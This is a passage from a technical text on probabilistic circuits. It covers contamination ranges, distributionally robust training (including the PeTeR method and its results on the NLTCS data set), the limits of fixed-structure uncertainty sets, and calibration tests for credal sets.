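Unlike a set, a distribution also makes a weight of 0.67 much more plausible than 0.40, so one can compute an average and a spread for the answer. This requires a prior, and usually an assumption that errors in different weights are independent. A set requires neither, but its range has to cover the worst case at every node at once. If a product node multiplies ten separate copies of the contaminated node, the nominal value is 0.69¹⁰ = 0.024 and the range is 0.012 to 0.033. The lower limit requires all ten weights to be wrong in the same direction. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, and a distribution would then give a narrower range. If the errors have a common cause, such as one faulty sensor behind all ten, the wider range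 is safer.

### Training against altered data

A developer can also train a circuit to do reasonably well on every distribution in a set, which is called distributionally robust training. Peddi and colleagues did this for tractable models in 2022. In their method, an adversary changes up to a fixed number of yes-or-no values in each training record to lower the circuit's likelihood, and training adjusts the circuit's weights to raise it again. This requires the training data and a new training run.

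Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, harden a circuit that is already trained, without any data. They measure the size of a change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If distance counts the values that differ between two records, a radius of 1 allows one changed value per record on average. Starting from a trained circuit Q, they look for a circuit Q′ that solves

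maximise over Q′ the minimum over R of: average ln Q′(x), for x drawn from R

where R can be any circuit with Q's structure that lies within the chosen radius of Q. Computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even between two single products. PeTeR therefore uses a quantity that is never smaller than the true distance and that a program can compute exactly when the two circuits split their variables in the same way.

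Q′ and R both start as copies of Q, and the program then repeats two steps:

1. Draw samples from R and adjust the weights of Q′ to make them more probable.
2. Adjust the weights of R several times to make its records less probable under Q′, with a penalty for leaving the radius.

Computing the average of ln Q′ under R is #P-hard without determinism, so step 1 uses samples and step 2 lowers an upper bound on the average. Ciotinga and colleagues describe the goal as a guarantee over every distribution within the radius, but the procedure only approximates that goal and doesn't certify that it has found the worst R.

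The tests of PeTeR used seven yes-or-no data sets. The table gives the average log-likelihood on one of them, NLTCS, which has 16 columns. An adversary changed 1, 3 or 5 values in each altered record, matching the radius. The ordinary circuit scored −6.09 on unaltered records.

| Radius | Ordinary, altered | Peddi and colleagues, unaltered | Peddi and colleagues, altered | PeTeR, unaltered | PeTeR, altered |
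|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.26 | −9.36 | −10.91 | −6.79 | −9.31 |
| 3 | −18.43 | −10.34 | −11.14 | −7.79 | −11.56 |
| 5 | −23.02 | −10.86 | −10.61 | −9.90 | −11.75 |

At a radius of 1, PeTeR loses 0.7 nats on unaltered records and gains almost 2 on altered ones. Across data sets and radii, it beat the 2022 method in 19 of 21 comparisons on unaltered records and 19 of 21 on records with random changes. It was ahead in only 10 of the 21 adversarial tests, although Ciotinga and colleagues describe it as better on most of them. It won six of seven at radius 1, three at radius 3 and one at radius 5. They suggest this happens because the substitute distance overstates the true one, which makes the region PeTeR defends smaller than it appears.

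These adversarial tests are also easier than they sound, because the adversary chose its changes to hurt the ordinary circuit, and the same altered records were then used to test all three. An adversary that attacked the hardened circuit directly could do more damage.

Ciotinga and colleagues give no rule for choosing the radius, though the choice matters a lot. At radius 5, almost a third of the 16 values in an NLTCS record can change. A circuit that gave all 65,536 combinations of those values the same probability would score −11.09 on any records, altered or not, which is better than PeTeR's score on altered records at radius 3 or 5. An auditor can judge a radius by how often values are actually wrong. If re-inspection finds that 2% of values are wrong in records with 50 columns, the average record has one wrong value, and a radius of about 1 makes sense. A hardened circuit still returns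 a single exact number for every question, and for ordinary records that number comes from a worse model than the original, so the auditor should repeat the calibration tests on the hardened circuit.

### What varying the weights cannot reach

All of these methods keep the circuit's structure, so their ranges can miss the true probability when that structure is wrong. In the coin example, the tree gives the flag a probability of 0.5 when A=1 and B=0, but the true probability is 0.95. With a contamination of 0.1, the range is 0.45 to 0.55. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range of 0.499 to 0.501 after 500 records with A=1.

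The upper limit reaches 0.95 only at ε = 0.9, when the range is 0.05 to 0.95 and almost uninformative. Even then, no tree in the set is right, because the flag depends only on A in all of them. A tree that gives 0.95 when A=1 and B=0 also gives 0.95 when A=1 and B=1, where the true probability is 0.05.

PeTeR has the same limitation. The tree's distribution becomes P if 0.45 of its probability is moved by one flip of the flag, so P is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.45 from the tree, well within a radius of 1. But R must have the tree's structure, so the adversary can never choose P.

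One option is to mix the tree with arbitrary distributions over all eight combinations, including distributions that no tree can represent. At ε = 0.1 this gives a range of 0.35 to 0.65. The range includes 0.95 only once ε reaches about 0.69, when it is again 0.05 to 0.95. This protects against any missing dependence, but it is too cautious to be useful here.

Letting the structure vary is better. With the four-product circuit that repaired the tree, a 95% interval for the flag when A=1 and B=0 runs from roughly 0.92 to 0.98 after 1,000 records. A developer who is unsure which structure is right can put both circuits in one set and report 0.5 to 0.95. That range contains the truth, and the auditor can see from its width that the answer depends on the structure. This approach works only if at least one circuit in the set represents the dependence, so a set of trees would not help.

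### Testing whether a set can contain the truth

When the same evidence recurs, an auditor can test a range by counting outcomes, as for a single answer. Jams occurred in 600 of 1,000 rainy records, which was enough to rule out 0.7355. That rate is only 1.2 standard errors below the contaminated circuit's lower limit of 0.618, so the auditor can't reject the range. If 6,000 of 10,000 rainy records contained a jam, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors and the auditor could reject the whole range.

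For inputs that don't recur, Jürgens and colleagues proposed a calibration test for sets in 2025. If the set contains the true probabilities for every input, then some way of picking a member, or a mixture of members, for each input gives calibrated probabilities. If no such way exists, the truth lies outside the set for at least some inputs. An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues required one mixture to be calibrated across all inputs, which is too strict because different members may be right for different inputs.

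An auditor could run such a test on a credal circuit as follows:

1. Choose several settings of the weights from the set, including extreme ones, and compute each setting's class probabilities for a few thousand held-out cases.
2. On half of the cases, train a small neural network to choose a mixture of those settings for each input, scored by log-loss or the Brier score.
3. On the other half, measure how far the mixture's probabilities are from the frequencies.
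4. Use consistency sampling, with about 1,000 rounds of simulated outcomes, to see how large the error would be if the mixture were calibrated.
5. Reject the set if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

If the network in step 2 trains badly, it can miss a good mixture and cause a valid set to be rejected. The auditor should therefore try more than one network before relying on a rejection.

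Passing is weaker evidence, because calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a set to contain the truth. The range of 0.45 to 0.55 for the flag contains 0.5, and always answering 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so in principle the set passes even though the truth is far outside it. In practice, the test may still catch the error. A network that receives both coins and is trained only on log-loss will learn to pick the limits of the range, 0.55 when the coins differ and 0.45 when they match. The flag is then up in 95% of the cases with a stated 0.55, so the test rejects the set. The test would miss the error if the network received only the flag and A, because training would not move its answer away from 0.5.

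A very wide set also passes easily. Hofman and colleagues therefore score sets on coverage, the share of inputs whose true probabilities lie in the set, and efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of the ranges. A set whose ranges all run from 0 to 1 has 100% coverage and zero efficiency. An auditor can compute efficiency from the ranges alone, but measuring coverage requires the true probabilities, which are rarely available outside simulations.
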